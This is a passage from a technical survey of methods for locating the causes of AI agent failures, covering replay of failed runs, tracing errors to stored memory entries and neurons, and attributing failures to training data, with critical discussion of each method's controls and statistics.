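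For each failed run, the language model DeepSeek-R1 received the log, any error messages and the task's true solution. Starting from the first step, it wrote a corrected action for each step in turn, and the agents redid everything after that step. The first step whose correction led to success counted as the decisive error.

This search can easily stop too soon, because it ends at the first success and the agents are partly random. If the real error is at step 6 and a rerun from any earlier step has a 20% chance of avoiding it by luck, the search has a 67% chance of stopping at one of the first five steps. Hints add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1, which had the solution, not to reveal all of it, but even a hint at an early step could make a run succeed when the real error came later.

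For successful runs, they planted a fault by corrupting a randomly chosen step and having the agents redo the rest. If the run then failed, they used the corrupted step as the label. This label gives the exact position of the planted fault, but the fault may not have caused the failure, because the agents could have made an unrelated mistake later. Rerunning from the same step without the corruption would show how often that happens.

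The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs from six multi-agent systems. The localizer trained on them reads a log without replaying the run. Tested on unseen runs without access to the solutions, it found the labeled step in 18.9% of coding runs, 57.6% of mathematics runs and 35.6% of general agent tasks. The best of eight other models scored 14.2%, 46.0% and 29.8%. These figures measure agreement with the replay labels, including any that are wrong.

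### Testing a diagnosis: DoVer

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used replay to test a diagnosis of a specific failure. Their system saves the agents' state at every step. After a failure, GPT-4o divides the log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and names a suspected step in each attempt. It then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step, and the agents continue from there. The system runs each edit three times.

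An edit confirms the diagnosis if at least two of the three runs succeed. It refutes the diagnosis if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs, but fewer than two runs succeed and the agents make little progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents do not follow the edit.

| Failed tasks | Edits tested | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
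|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a fourth set, of school mathematics problems, 49.0% of the runs succeeded.

The result of a replay depends heavily on the replacement step, as the inconclusive cases show. In one, the edit was an instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the reading of PDF files, edits alone were enough to solve three previously inconclusive tasks. A replay may therefore fail because the diagnosis was wrong, the edit was poor, or the agent could not carry out the edit.

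Ma and colleagues also reexamined the labels for 29 Who&When logs and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of the 14 cases, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own possible decisive error. In seven of the 14, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so part of the low accuracy of model judges comes from uncertain labels.

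### Successes that would have happened anyway

Ma and colleagues do not report rerunning from the same step with the original instruction, so it is unclear how many of the rescued runs succeeded because of the edit.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include this control. They collected 62 failed runs in a simulated back office of an online shop and asked 13 models to name one step and one replacement action for each. A program restored the run, made the replacement and had the same agent continue five times. It then did the same with the agent's original action:

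```
repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action
```

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points. Its replacement actions led to success in 55.8% of continuations, compared with about 4.5% for the original actions at the same steps. The other models scored between 32.3 and 48.4, and no difference between any two models was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

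Repeating the original action at randomly chosen steps led to success in 27.7% of continuations, probably because many of those steps came before the decisive mistake, so the agent had another chance to avoid it. The control must therefore start from the same step as the replacement. Without this control, a method that picked steps at random and changed nothing would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

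Three runs are weak evidence for a diagnosis. An agent that recovers by itself at the same 28% rate will succeed in at least two of three runs about 19% of the time, which is more often than DoVer confirmed a diagnosis on either set of Who&When tasks. DoVer's agents may recover less often on those harder tasks, but only a control could show this. An engineer needs about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

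A repair can also succeed at a step other than the first mistake. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the agent failed because its email to a customer was incomplete. Rewriting the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original. Looking up an order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none. Both changes helped, but replaying the run does not establish which step was at fault. Canale and Soulis also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the most popular step. GPT-6 Astra came first in that ranking, but eighth when the models were ranked by repair.

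In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent make the suspected decision again, so nobody has to choose a replacement. The causal ranking of decisions in MiniGrid used random actions for the same purpose, but an agent's new choice is usually more sensible than a random one. However, redoing one step also leads to new choices at every later step. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it right 30% of the time. Redoing either step 1 or step 2 then rescues 30% of runs, even though step 1 is irrelevant, while redoing step 3 rescues none.

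Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference, here step 2. This resembles the first fatal step, except that it depends on whether this agent would recover, not whether any sequence of actions could. The step identified also depends on the number of replays, since a small effect at a late step is hard to detect with only a few. Shah tested the method on two artificial models with known causes, and it identified the right step in the one that had a single cause.

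### Restoring the original run

All these tests assume that the restored run is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, checked this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored five copies of each, and continued every copy with the same fixed rule for choosing actions.

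The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed in the copies. Saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in all cases, so comparing only the results would have missed the problem. The experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show whether such differences would change an agent's behavior.

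An engineer usually has no control over the randomness of a model that runs on a company's servers. Starting the original and changed versions from the same restored state and repeating each many times still gives a fair comparison, even if that state differs slightly from the one in the original run.

Some runs cannot be restored because they include actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a real email. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Logs alone are also not enough to restore a run. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the published Who&When logs lacked the saved states they needed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against correcting the log without changing the environment to match. If the agent has issued a wrong refund, deleting the refund only from its history creates a situation that no real run would reach.

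### When two errors are each enough

Single replays miss the causes of over-determined failures, just as single changes to a program do. If one agent selects the wrong lamp and another, working separately, enters the wrong address, AgenTracer's search would label neither step unless an agent happened to avoid its mistake on the rerun.

Such replays apply what is known in law as the but-for test, which is whether the outcome would have occurred without the action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to sets of actions in a sequence of decisions by several agents. Like SoftRex, they look for a smallest set of actions that prevents the failure when changed, so the choice of lamp and the address together form one cause.

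When agents react to a correction, the smallest set of decisions that must change to prevent a failure can include a harmless one. In one example from the literature, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if the water is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If we change only that action, the assassin uses the second chance and the victim still dies. The smallest set that prevents the death therefore includes the assassin's second decision, which in the actual run was to do nothing. Language-model agents can behave similarly. The agent in FAMAS's fish bag example repeated its bad search 18 steps later, so correcting the first search might only have delayed the failure.

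Triantafyllou and colleagues split the set according to what each agent knew. An action belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed run. The first poisoning meets this condition, but the second decision does not, because the assassin would now find the water clean. The second decision becomes a contingency, which the experimenter must control to reveal the effect of the first action. In a replay, this would mean correcting the first bad search and preventing the agent from repeating it.

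Holding later actions fixed can mislead too. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. A widely used definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl allows the experimenter to move the antidote to the wine while keeping the poison there. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, although the real assassin would have switched to the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard's choice because changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim.

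Triantafyllou and colleagues also assign each agent a degree of responsibility. In the lamp example, each agent took one of the two actions in the cause, so each gets 1/2. An earlier formula would also give the assassin 1/2 for the poisoned water, because preventing the death takes two changes, but it would give 1 to an assassin who would never have tried again. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count an agent's own contingencies, so both assassins get 1, and an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by being ready to repeat its mistake.

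Their definitions require a complete causal model, including how chance affected the run. When agents or environments are random, several models can match on every probability but differ on what would have happened in one particular run. Replaying with new random draws avoids this problem by measuring how often the changed run succeeds instead.

Testing sets of steps also takes a lot of computation. Canale and Soulis's failed runs had 66 steps on average, which gives 2,145 pairs, or more than 10,000 continuations at five per pair. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) find causes with less computation by using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising combinations. Shah instead samples combinations, keeping some of the original steps and redoing the others, and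 averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure. In an artificial example where failure required errors at two steps, those steps got shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step got almost nothing.

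## Tracing failures to an agent's stored memories: MemTrace and related systems

Replaying a failed run can go back only to the run's first step. If the delivery robot relied on an old note that lists the locked door as always open, the mistake happened before the run began. Correcting the robot's turn at the junction would fix this delivery, but the note would stay in memory and cause the same mistake again.

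For language-model agents, "memory unit" usually means an entry in an external store, such as a database of notes that the agent can search. The term can also mean a unit inside a neural network, especially a recurrent one, whose activity carries information from one step to the next. Nearly all recent work on tracing failures to memory deals with stored entries. The best-known attempt to apply SBFL to units inside a network dates from 2019.

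### How a stored entry goes wrong

An agent's memory system writes, updates, deletes, and retrieves entries. After a conversation or task, a language model writes down what seems worth keeping. It then compares the new text with similar entries, which it may update by merging or overwriting, or delete. When a new task begins, a search retrieves the few entries that match it best and adds them to the model's prompt. Any of these operations can lose or distort a fact, and nobody notices until a later task depends on it.

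In an example from *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) told a memory system that a character called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system recorded that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but dropped the threshold. When they later asked whether Thorne would start one with his motivation at 5 out of 10, the model lacked the information to answer.

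MemFail locates such faults with a fixed series of checks. A language model looks for any trace of the needed fact in the store, then checks whether the important details survived, whether the search returned the entry, and whether the agent used it. The first check that fails determines the type of fault. On 100 examples that people had also graded, the model identified the type correctly 98.4% of the time. In the four memory systems tested, most faults were lost details or failed retrievals. The checks work only because the researchers wrote the questions and knew which facts each one needed, and the checks don't show which operation lost the fact.

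### MemTrace: following a fact through the system

In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to find the exact operation that caused a failure. They add recording statements to the memory system's source code and build an execution graph from the records. The graph's nodes are operations, such as a search or a call to a language model, and variables, such as messages, entries and prompts. Arrows show which variables each operation used and produced. The graph can therefore connect a wrong answer to an entry, the update that changed the entry, and the original message, even if hundreds of unrelated operations came in between. The graphs have about 2,260 nodes on average.

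Deng and colleagues try to locate the operation that made the decisive error, which they define in nearly the same way as Who&When does, as an error whose correction would have prevented the failure. They never make the correction and rerun the agent, because changing an early memory entry could mean redoing hundreds of later interactions.

MemTrace searches for the operation in four steps:

1. It combines the question with the correct answer and searches the original messages for those likely to contain the needed fact.
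2. It starts with the earliest of these and shows a language model the operations that involved it.
3. If those operations look correct, the model chooses which of their outputs to follow next.
4. The search ends when the model finds the operation that lost or distorted the fact, or when it reaches a limit on steps.

The search therefore mostly runs forward, from the message that contained the fact to the point where the fact disappeared. A version that uses less computation omits the arrows and has the model search the text of all operations by keyword.

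To test both versions, Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on long conversations and labeled 160 failures, 40 from each system. Three people labeled each failure independently and settled disagreements by majority or discussion. Along the way, they discarded nearly a third of the apparent failures because the memory system was not at fault. In 67 of these cases the test question or its reference answer was faulty, and in three the automatic grader was wrong.

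The table shows how often GPT-5.4 named the exact faulty operation (% of failures).

| Memory system | Reading the whole log | MemTrace | Keyword version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context (keeps the conversation in the prompt) | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| RAG (stores and searches the raw text) | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 (extracts facts and revises them) | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS (extracts facts, searches in several stages) | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
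| All | 18.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The high scores on RAG are less impressive because RAG stores text unchanged, so only the search or the final answer can be at fault. Mem0 is a better test because the fault may lie in any of many earlier operations. On Mem0, MemTrace raised accuracy from 5% to 59%. On EverMemOS, it named the right type of error in 55% of failures but the exact operation in only 7.5%. Results also depend heavily on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, no method found more than about 14% of the faulty operations overall.

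Even so, the diagnoses helped with repairs. Deng and colleagues used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite. After three rounds, Mem0's score on one set of conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

### Planting errors in memory: MemDoctor

MemTrace's labels, like those of Who&When, are people's judgments about causes. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead tested for causes by experiment. Their system stores text and images, and they divide its work into writing, updating, retrieving and answering. For 467 wrong answers, they replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. This traced 394 failures to a stage: 38% to answering, 34% to retrieving, 18% to writing and 10% to updating.

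They also planted errors. They took questions the system had answered correctly, had a language model alter the records containing the needed fact, and replayed the rest of the conversation. Any edit changes the input to later model calls, so some answers may change even if the edit introduces no error. They therefore gave each planted error in the stored text a control, which usually reversed the order of the sentences in the same records without changing any fact.

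| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact left out when writing | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| False value written | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Fact lost in an update | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| Search misses the right records | 289 | 45% | no control |
| Search adds similar but irrelevant records | 320 | 8% | 8% |

The control for the last row added the least similar records instead and did just as much harm, so those 8% are not evidence that misleadingly similar records are especially harmful.

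Errors raised the failure rate much less when another record or image supported the right answer. A false value raised it by 10 percentage points with such support and by 68 points without it. For missing facts, the increases were 5 and 59 points. This is another case of coincidental correctness, since many successful runs can involve a faulty record.

Of the wrong answers that followed a false value, 97% cited the false record as evidence, so they look well supported to anyone reading the log. An early version of the system read the whole memory trace at once and identified the answering stage as the cause in 74% of its first diagnoses.

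The final version checks the stages backward. It prompts the model to list the facts needed to answer the question, then searches the retrieved records for them. If a fact appears only among lower-ranked records, that points to retrieval. If it appears only in an earlier version of a record, that points to an update. If it is in neither place, or is wrong in every version, the fault lies in the writing stage. This procedure doesn't require the correct answer.

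On 247 failures with planted errors, MemDoctor named the right stage in 67% of cases. The scoring was generous because the system had up to five attempts, was told after each one that its answer was still wrong, and got credit if any attempt named the right stage. With only four stages to choose from, trying a different one each time would also score well. Without feedback, MemDoctor detected no error in two-thirds of the cases with a false value. If all the records give the same false value, checking them against each other cannot reveal the error.

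### Looking for the failed stage inside the model

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, look for signs of the failed stage in the model's internal activity. They distinguish between writing facts, managing them (deciding whether to add, update, delete or leave an entry) and reading them to answer a question. Using a transcoder, a tool that splits the activity in the network's layers into separate features, they identified 30 features typical of each operation.

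To diagnose a failure, they recreate the final reading call and switch off each group of features in turn. They blame the operation whose features most reduce the probability of the model's answer when switched off. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, this matched the label in 147 of 193 failures, or 76.2%. A language model that read the full trace reached 73.1%, matching only six fewer. The feature method's accuracy was 57.1% with a smaller model and 70.4% with a larger one.

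Six failures are too few to establish an advantage, especially since a language model helped assign the labels and agreed with people in only 84% of the cases people checked. The paper reports that always naming the most common stage would be right 51.0% of the time, but its counts (76 writing, 38 managing and 79 reading failures) give 41%.

The method is also hard to interpret as a causal test, because it changes the model's activity during reading, not what happened when the agent wrote or managed the entry. If the agent never stored a fact, switching off features at reading time cannot show what storing it would have done. A pattern that accompanies writing failures can still identify them, but this is the same kind of evidence as a suspiciousness score. The "reading" label also covers every case in which the store contained the right fact but the answer was wrong, so an engineer would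 still have to find out whether the search or the model was at fault.

### Counting retrievals as coverage

As of December 2026, no published system seems to have ranked individual memory entries with an SBFL formula, although SkillMorph ranks actions this way and SkillSmith ranks skills and tools.

In an invented example, the delivery robot attempts 20 deliveries and fails at eight. An entry counts as covered if the robot retrieved it during the delivery. The last column shows the scores after an engineer corrects the note about the door and repeats the same deliveries. Three still fail.

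| Entry | Correct? | ef | ep | Ochiai | Ochiai after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The east door is always open | no | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| The lab is just past the east door | yes | 5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| The robot carries one parcel at a time | yes | 8 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| The archive is on the third floor | yes | 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The false note ranks high because the robot retrieved it in five failing runs and only one passing run, when the door happened to be open. But the note about the lab's location has the same score because the robot always retrieves the two together, so no formula can separate them.

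The other three failures occurred because the robot never stored the fact that the elevator stops running at six in the evening, although somebody had told it. The table has no row for a missing entry, just as it would have none for a missing line of code, so after the repair the entry about the archive ranks first. It is correct, but the robot retrieves it mainly for deliveries that need the elevator, and those are more likely to fail.

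Overwritten facts can disappear in the same way. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a small model replaced a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking. A later question about the car would probably not retrieve the hiking entry, so the damaged entry would not be covered in the runs it harmed. If an update only changes a value, an engineer could rank each version of the entry as a separate component and compare runs that retrieved the old version with runs that retrieved the new one.

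*AdMem* (2026) comes closest to this kind of ranking. It estimates how useful each entry is and lowers the estimate when the entry is retrieved and the agent then fails. The system eventually stops retrieving entries that keep accompanying failures, and deletes them. The paper acknowledges that this penalizes entries for being retrieved, whether or not the agent used them. When an action fails because of a broken tool, for example, the estimate drops for every entry retrieved for that action.

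### Removing or supplying an entry

Removing entries one at a time can distinguish between two that always appear together. The procedure in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) first repeats the run to check that the failure is stable. It then sorts the entries by how often the agent retrieves them and removes each in turn, rerunning the task after each removal until the failure stops. Sorting by suspiciousness instead might find the faulty entry sooner. In the robot's case, deleting the false note should help, but deleting the lab's location should not.

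This test fails if two entries contain the same falsehood, because removing either one leaves the other in place. *MeClear* (2026) therefore measures the effect of adding an entry to many combinations of other entries, which can reveal harm that removing one entry at a time misses.

Task difficulty is easier to rule out. *ConMem* (2026) answers the same question with and without one memory, so the difficulty is the same both times. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) also proposes intervening on retrieval to measure how useful a memory is.

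Removing entries from an agent's memory can't show that a fact it needed was never stored. Detecting a missing fact requires supplying the right information and checking whether the agent recovers. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) first replaces the agent's search with a perfect search over the entries the agent wrote, then gives the agent the correct context directly. Improvement at the first step suggests a fault in retrieval, and further improvement at the second suggests a fault in writing to memory. The paper treats the result as a candidate for the faulty stage, not as an exact division of blame between stages.

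An engineer who cannot inspect or replace any part of a memory system can still investigate a failure by asking the system more questions. *MemDerive* (2026) queries the system directly for the facts behind a wrong answer. If the robot can report when the elevator stops but doesn't use this when planning a delivery, the fact is in memory and the robot failed to gather it for the plan. If the robot cannot report the time, the fact may be missing from memory, or the search may be unable to reach it.

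### Ranking neurons: DeepFault

In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied SBFL to the neurons of a network, the other sense of "memory units". Their networks were image classifiers, not agents. Each image is a test that passes if the network classifies it correctly. The test covers a neuron if the neuron's activity exceeds a threshold. The researchers put the usual four counts for each neuron into the Tarantula, Ochiai and D* formulas to rank the neurons in the hidden layers. They ranked the neurons separately for each class of image, because images of the same class activate similar neurons.

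To check the ranking, they slightly altered images that the network had classified correctly to make the top-ranked neurons more active, and did the same for randomly chosen neurons from similar layers. The table shows the share of altered images that one network per data set still classified correctly, using the ten top-ranked neurons.

| Data set | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
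| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 23% | 20% | 23% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 (small color photographs) | 20% | 16% | 90% | 79% |

Except for D* on CIFAR-10, the rankings clearly identified neurons that can change the network's decision. This doesn't show that training had set these neurons' weights improperly, as Eniser and colleagues conclude. Suppose a neuron responds to features of an eight. It will be active whenever the network mistakes a three for an eight, so it will look suspicious among images of threes. Making it more active will also cause the network to classify more threes as eights, even if the neuron detects eights correctly. A better test would be to retrain or repair the suspicious neurons and check whether the original mistakes disappear, or to plant a fault in a known neuron and check its rank.

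Later work extended the idea for image classifiers and similar networks. For example, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) considers paths through the network. Eniser and colleagues had noted that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, were untested, and no later study seems to have used SBFL to rank the neurons of a recurrent or reinforcement learning network.

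Applying DeepFault to an agent would also require a new definition of coverage, because a policy runs at every step of an episode, whereas a classifier processes each image once. Over hundreds of steps, most neurons will probably exceed the threshold at least once, so nearly every episode would cover them and their scores would tie. Counting how often each neuron is active would avoid some ties, but a failing agent spends its time in different states from a successful one. Neurons that merely respond to those states would then look suspicious, like the healthy sensors of the staggering four-legged robot.

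## Removing training experiences to find the harmful ones

An engineer can delete a false note from an agent's memory before the next run. The effects of a training episode are much harder to remove, because training blends the effects of all episodes into the same network weights. Suppose the delivery robot keeps pushing against a locked door because of something in its training data. The most direct way to find the episodes responsible is to leave some out, retrain the robot and see whether it still pushes.

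### The leave-one-out effect

The leave-one-out effect of a training episode is the change in performance when the engineer retrains the agent without it:

```
leave-one-out effect = performance after training without the episode
                       − performance after training on all the data
```

If the effect is positive, the agent does better without the episode, so the episode was harmful. The same definition works for a single step or a group of episodes.

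Measuring this effect for every piece of data takes far too long. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*, Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023) needed about 8,000 seconds to train a simulated robot for 100,000 steps. Retraining it once for each step would take about 25 years. The total time grows with the square of the training length, because longer training produces more steps to remove and makes each retraining longer.

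Retraining the agent once for each removed episode is not enough, because two agents trained on the same data can behave differently. Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained on data about concrete, in which this randomness hid the effects of removing single examples. The researchers could measure these effects only by averaging over a very large number of retrainings.

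### A coverage table for training episodes

We learn more from each retraining if we leave out many episodes at once. To apply SBFL directly, we treat training episodes as the components and each agent retrained on a random half of them as a "run". An agent covers an episode if it was retrained on it, and fails if it does badly in a test, for example by getting stuck at locked doors.

In an invented example, the robot's training set has 1,000 recorded episodes. The engineer trains eight agents, and five fail. The table shows three of the episodes.

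| Training episode | ef | nf | ep | np | Failure rate with the episode | Failure rate without it | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes a jammed door until it opens | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | 25% | 0.89 |
| Robot delivers a parcel to the archive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Robot takes a detour around a closed corridor | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.45 |

Because the subsets are random, any difference in failure rates too large to be chance was caused by the episode. The same reasoning applies when Pouget and colleagues overrule decisions at random. The method needs a fixed set of recorded episodes, so that leaving one out does not change the others.

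The choice of formula hardly matters in this design. When every episode is in the training data of the same number of agents, as in the table, Ochiai, Tarantula and D* all rank the episodes in the same order as the difference in failure rates does.

The number of agents matters much more, and eight are far too few. If a separate coin toss decides whether each agent trains on each episode, an episode with no effect has a 3.5% chance of scoring 0.89 or more. Among 1,000 harmless episodes, about 35 would look at least as suspicious as the one with the jammed door. Many episodes would also tie, because eight agents allow only 256 patterns of inclusion.

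Suppose training on an episode raises the failure rate from 50% to 60%. The engineer would need about 770 agents for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 2,300 after correcting for the 1,000 episodes tested. Every agent here provides evidence about all 1,000 episodes, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need hundreds of agents for each episode.

As with missing memory entries, removing data cannot reveal the cause if the robot fails because nobody recorded an episode with a locked door.

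### Datamodels, Banzhaf values and Shapley values

Nobody seems to have published this design with an SBFL formula, but Ilyas and colleagues developed a close relative for classifiers in *Datamodels* (2022). They trained many models on random subsets of the data, then fitted a second, simpler model that predicts a trained model's output from the contents of its subset. In its linear form, applied to agents, this would be:

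```
predicted performance = constant + sum of the weights of the included episodes
```

An episode's weight estimates how much including it changes performance. Fitting all the weights together corrects for coincidences in the sampling, such as a harmless episode that was often in the same subsets as a harmful one. The method can also use the measured performance directly, without a threshold between passing and failing. *DsDm* (2024) notes that the estimates approach the correct weights as the number of retrained models grows, but training those models takes a lot of compute.

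If each episode has a 50% chance of inclusion, the average difference between agents trained with and without a given episode also estimates its Banzhaf value, which is the average change from adding the episode to each possible subset of the others. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) applies this measure, which comes from the study of voting power, to training data. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou applied to training data in 2019, instead gives equal weight to each subset size, so the values of all episodes add up to their total effect.

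Shapley and Banzhaf values can both detect over-determined failures, which removing one episode at a time misses. Suppose three episodes show the robot opening a door by pushing, and training on any one of them is enough to make it fail. Removing one changes nothing, so all three leave-one-out effects are zero. In random subsets, an agent trained on the first episode always fails, while an agent trained without it fails only when its subset contains at least one of the other two, or three-quarters of the time. Each episode therefore has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 for failure, and its Shapley value is 1/3.

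*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) used datamodels to choose training data for robot arms that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of from rewards. It trained policies on random subsets of the data and calculated the weights from the results. The effects of single examples were too noisy to measure reliably, so it grouped the data into clusters, such as short stretches of consecutive steps.

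For 50 simulated tasks, the researchers mixed expert demonstrations with poor episodes from an agent that was still exploring, much as one might plant a fault to test a fault localization method. Policies trained on the top-ranked 10% of the data had an average success rate about 10% higher than those trained on the data selected by the best rival method. In one task, the top-ranked data mostly excluded the poor episodes, and the resulting policy succeeded seven times as often as one trained on all the data.

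In the tests with real robots, the most helpful and most harmful examples usually looked alike, so an engineer looking through the recordings would probably have missed the harmful ones. Dass and colleagues suggest that the examples differ in their actions, since similar scenes can come with very different movements. Training enough policies was impractical with the larger model used in these tests, so the researchers switched to gradient-based estimates of the weights.

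### Retraining without clusters of trajectories

Removing whole clusters also makes ordinary leave-one-out retraining practical. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The aim is to explain single decisions, such as why a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest moves left.

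Their method turns each trajectory, or a short piece of one, into a list of numbers and groups similar lists into clusters. For each cluster, it trains a new agent on the data without that cluster, then checks which agents choose the action most different from the original agent's in the state of interest. If several tie, it selects the cluster whose removal changes the dataset least.

In a small grid world with 60 trajectories in ten clusters, the method attributed every tested decision to one of three clusters. The most influential clusters contained trajectories about reaching the goal and avoiding lava. The results for Seaquest are harder to interpret. It had eight clusters, and the table shows four of them.

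| Cluster removed | Estimated return afterward (86.0 with all data) | States where the action changed | Change to the dataset (largest = 1) | Decisions attributed to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 0.31 | 26% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.90 | 3% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 1.00 | 4% |

Removing cluster 3 reduced the estimated return to nearly zero, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to it. More than half went to clusters 5 and 7, whose removal slightly raised the estimate. The tie-breaking rule probably explains this. Removing any one cluster changed the action in about 90% to 94% of states, so most clusters would have tied if the method only checked whether the action changed. The two clusters whose removal changed the dataset least then received the most attributions.

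It is also unclear how much the removed data contributed to such widespread changes. An agent retrained on all the data from a different random start might disagree with the original just as often, but the Seaquest results include no such agent. For debugging, the estimated returns are more useful than the attributions, because a rise in return after removing a cluster suggests that the cluster was harmful. However, increases of one to three points from single retrainings could easily be noise.

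Attempts to reproduce the work had mixed results. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return. The claim held in the grid world, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, or in the Atari game Q*Bert. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot and colleagues, 2024) found that the method was effective, but that its explanations were harder for people to interpret in more complex environments.

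Later work has changed what the clusters contain. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to segments with a single behavior, because a long trajectory may contain several. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studies agents that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy. It records new episodes from the trained agent, trains a copy on these recordings, and then trains further copies, each with one cluster of behavior left out. This can show which behaviors a copy needs to strike the same balance. But because the recordings were made after the agent was trained, the method cannot trace a fault to the training episodes that caused it.

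### PIToD: a network that can leave out its own experiences

*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called PIToD (Policy Iteration with Turn-over Dropout) to avoid retraining. It works on agents that store their experiences and train on them repeatedly. An experience here is a single step, with its state, action, reward and next state.

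PIToD uses dropout, which switches off part of a network during training. It assigns each experience about half the network at random, and training on that experience updates only this half. To estimate the effect of removing the experience, the researchers run the agent with the other half, which never trained on it directly.

In practice, they built each agent from 20 small networks and switched whole networks on or off. Single experiences had almost no measurable effect, so they grouped every 5,000 consecutive experiences and used the same selection of networks for the whole group. Each network trained on a random half of the groups. This resembles the coverage table of retrained agents, but with 20 networks inside one agent instead of eight separate agents.

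But these 20 networks are not independent. The agent also learns a Q-function, which predicts the return of each action, and it partly uses its own predictions as training targets. A bad experience can distort the predictions of the networks that trained on it, and these predictions then help to train the others. The researchers prove that the half of the networks that did not train on an experience is unaffected by it, but only by assuming that the other half learns almost entirely from that experience. The longest experiments had 300 groups, and each network trained on about 150 of them, so no single group is likely to have dominated.

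Hiraoka and colleagues did not compare PIToD's estimates with retrained agents, so nobody has shown how closely the estimates match real removal. They checked only whether the half of the network that trained on an experience fitted it better than the other half did. Chance would give 50%. For the Q-function, this was true of more than 90% of experiences for all four simulated robots. For the policy, it was true of more than 70% for every robot and more than 90% for at least one. This shows that the two halves learned different things, but a method could pass this check and still give wrong estimates of how an experience affects the return.

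For a simulated humanoid, estimating the effects of removing each group of experiences took about one day, while retraining the agent without each group would have taken an estimated 462 days.

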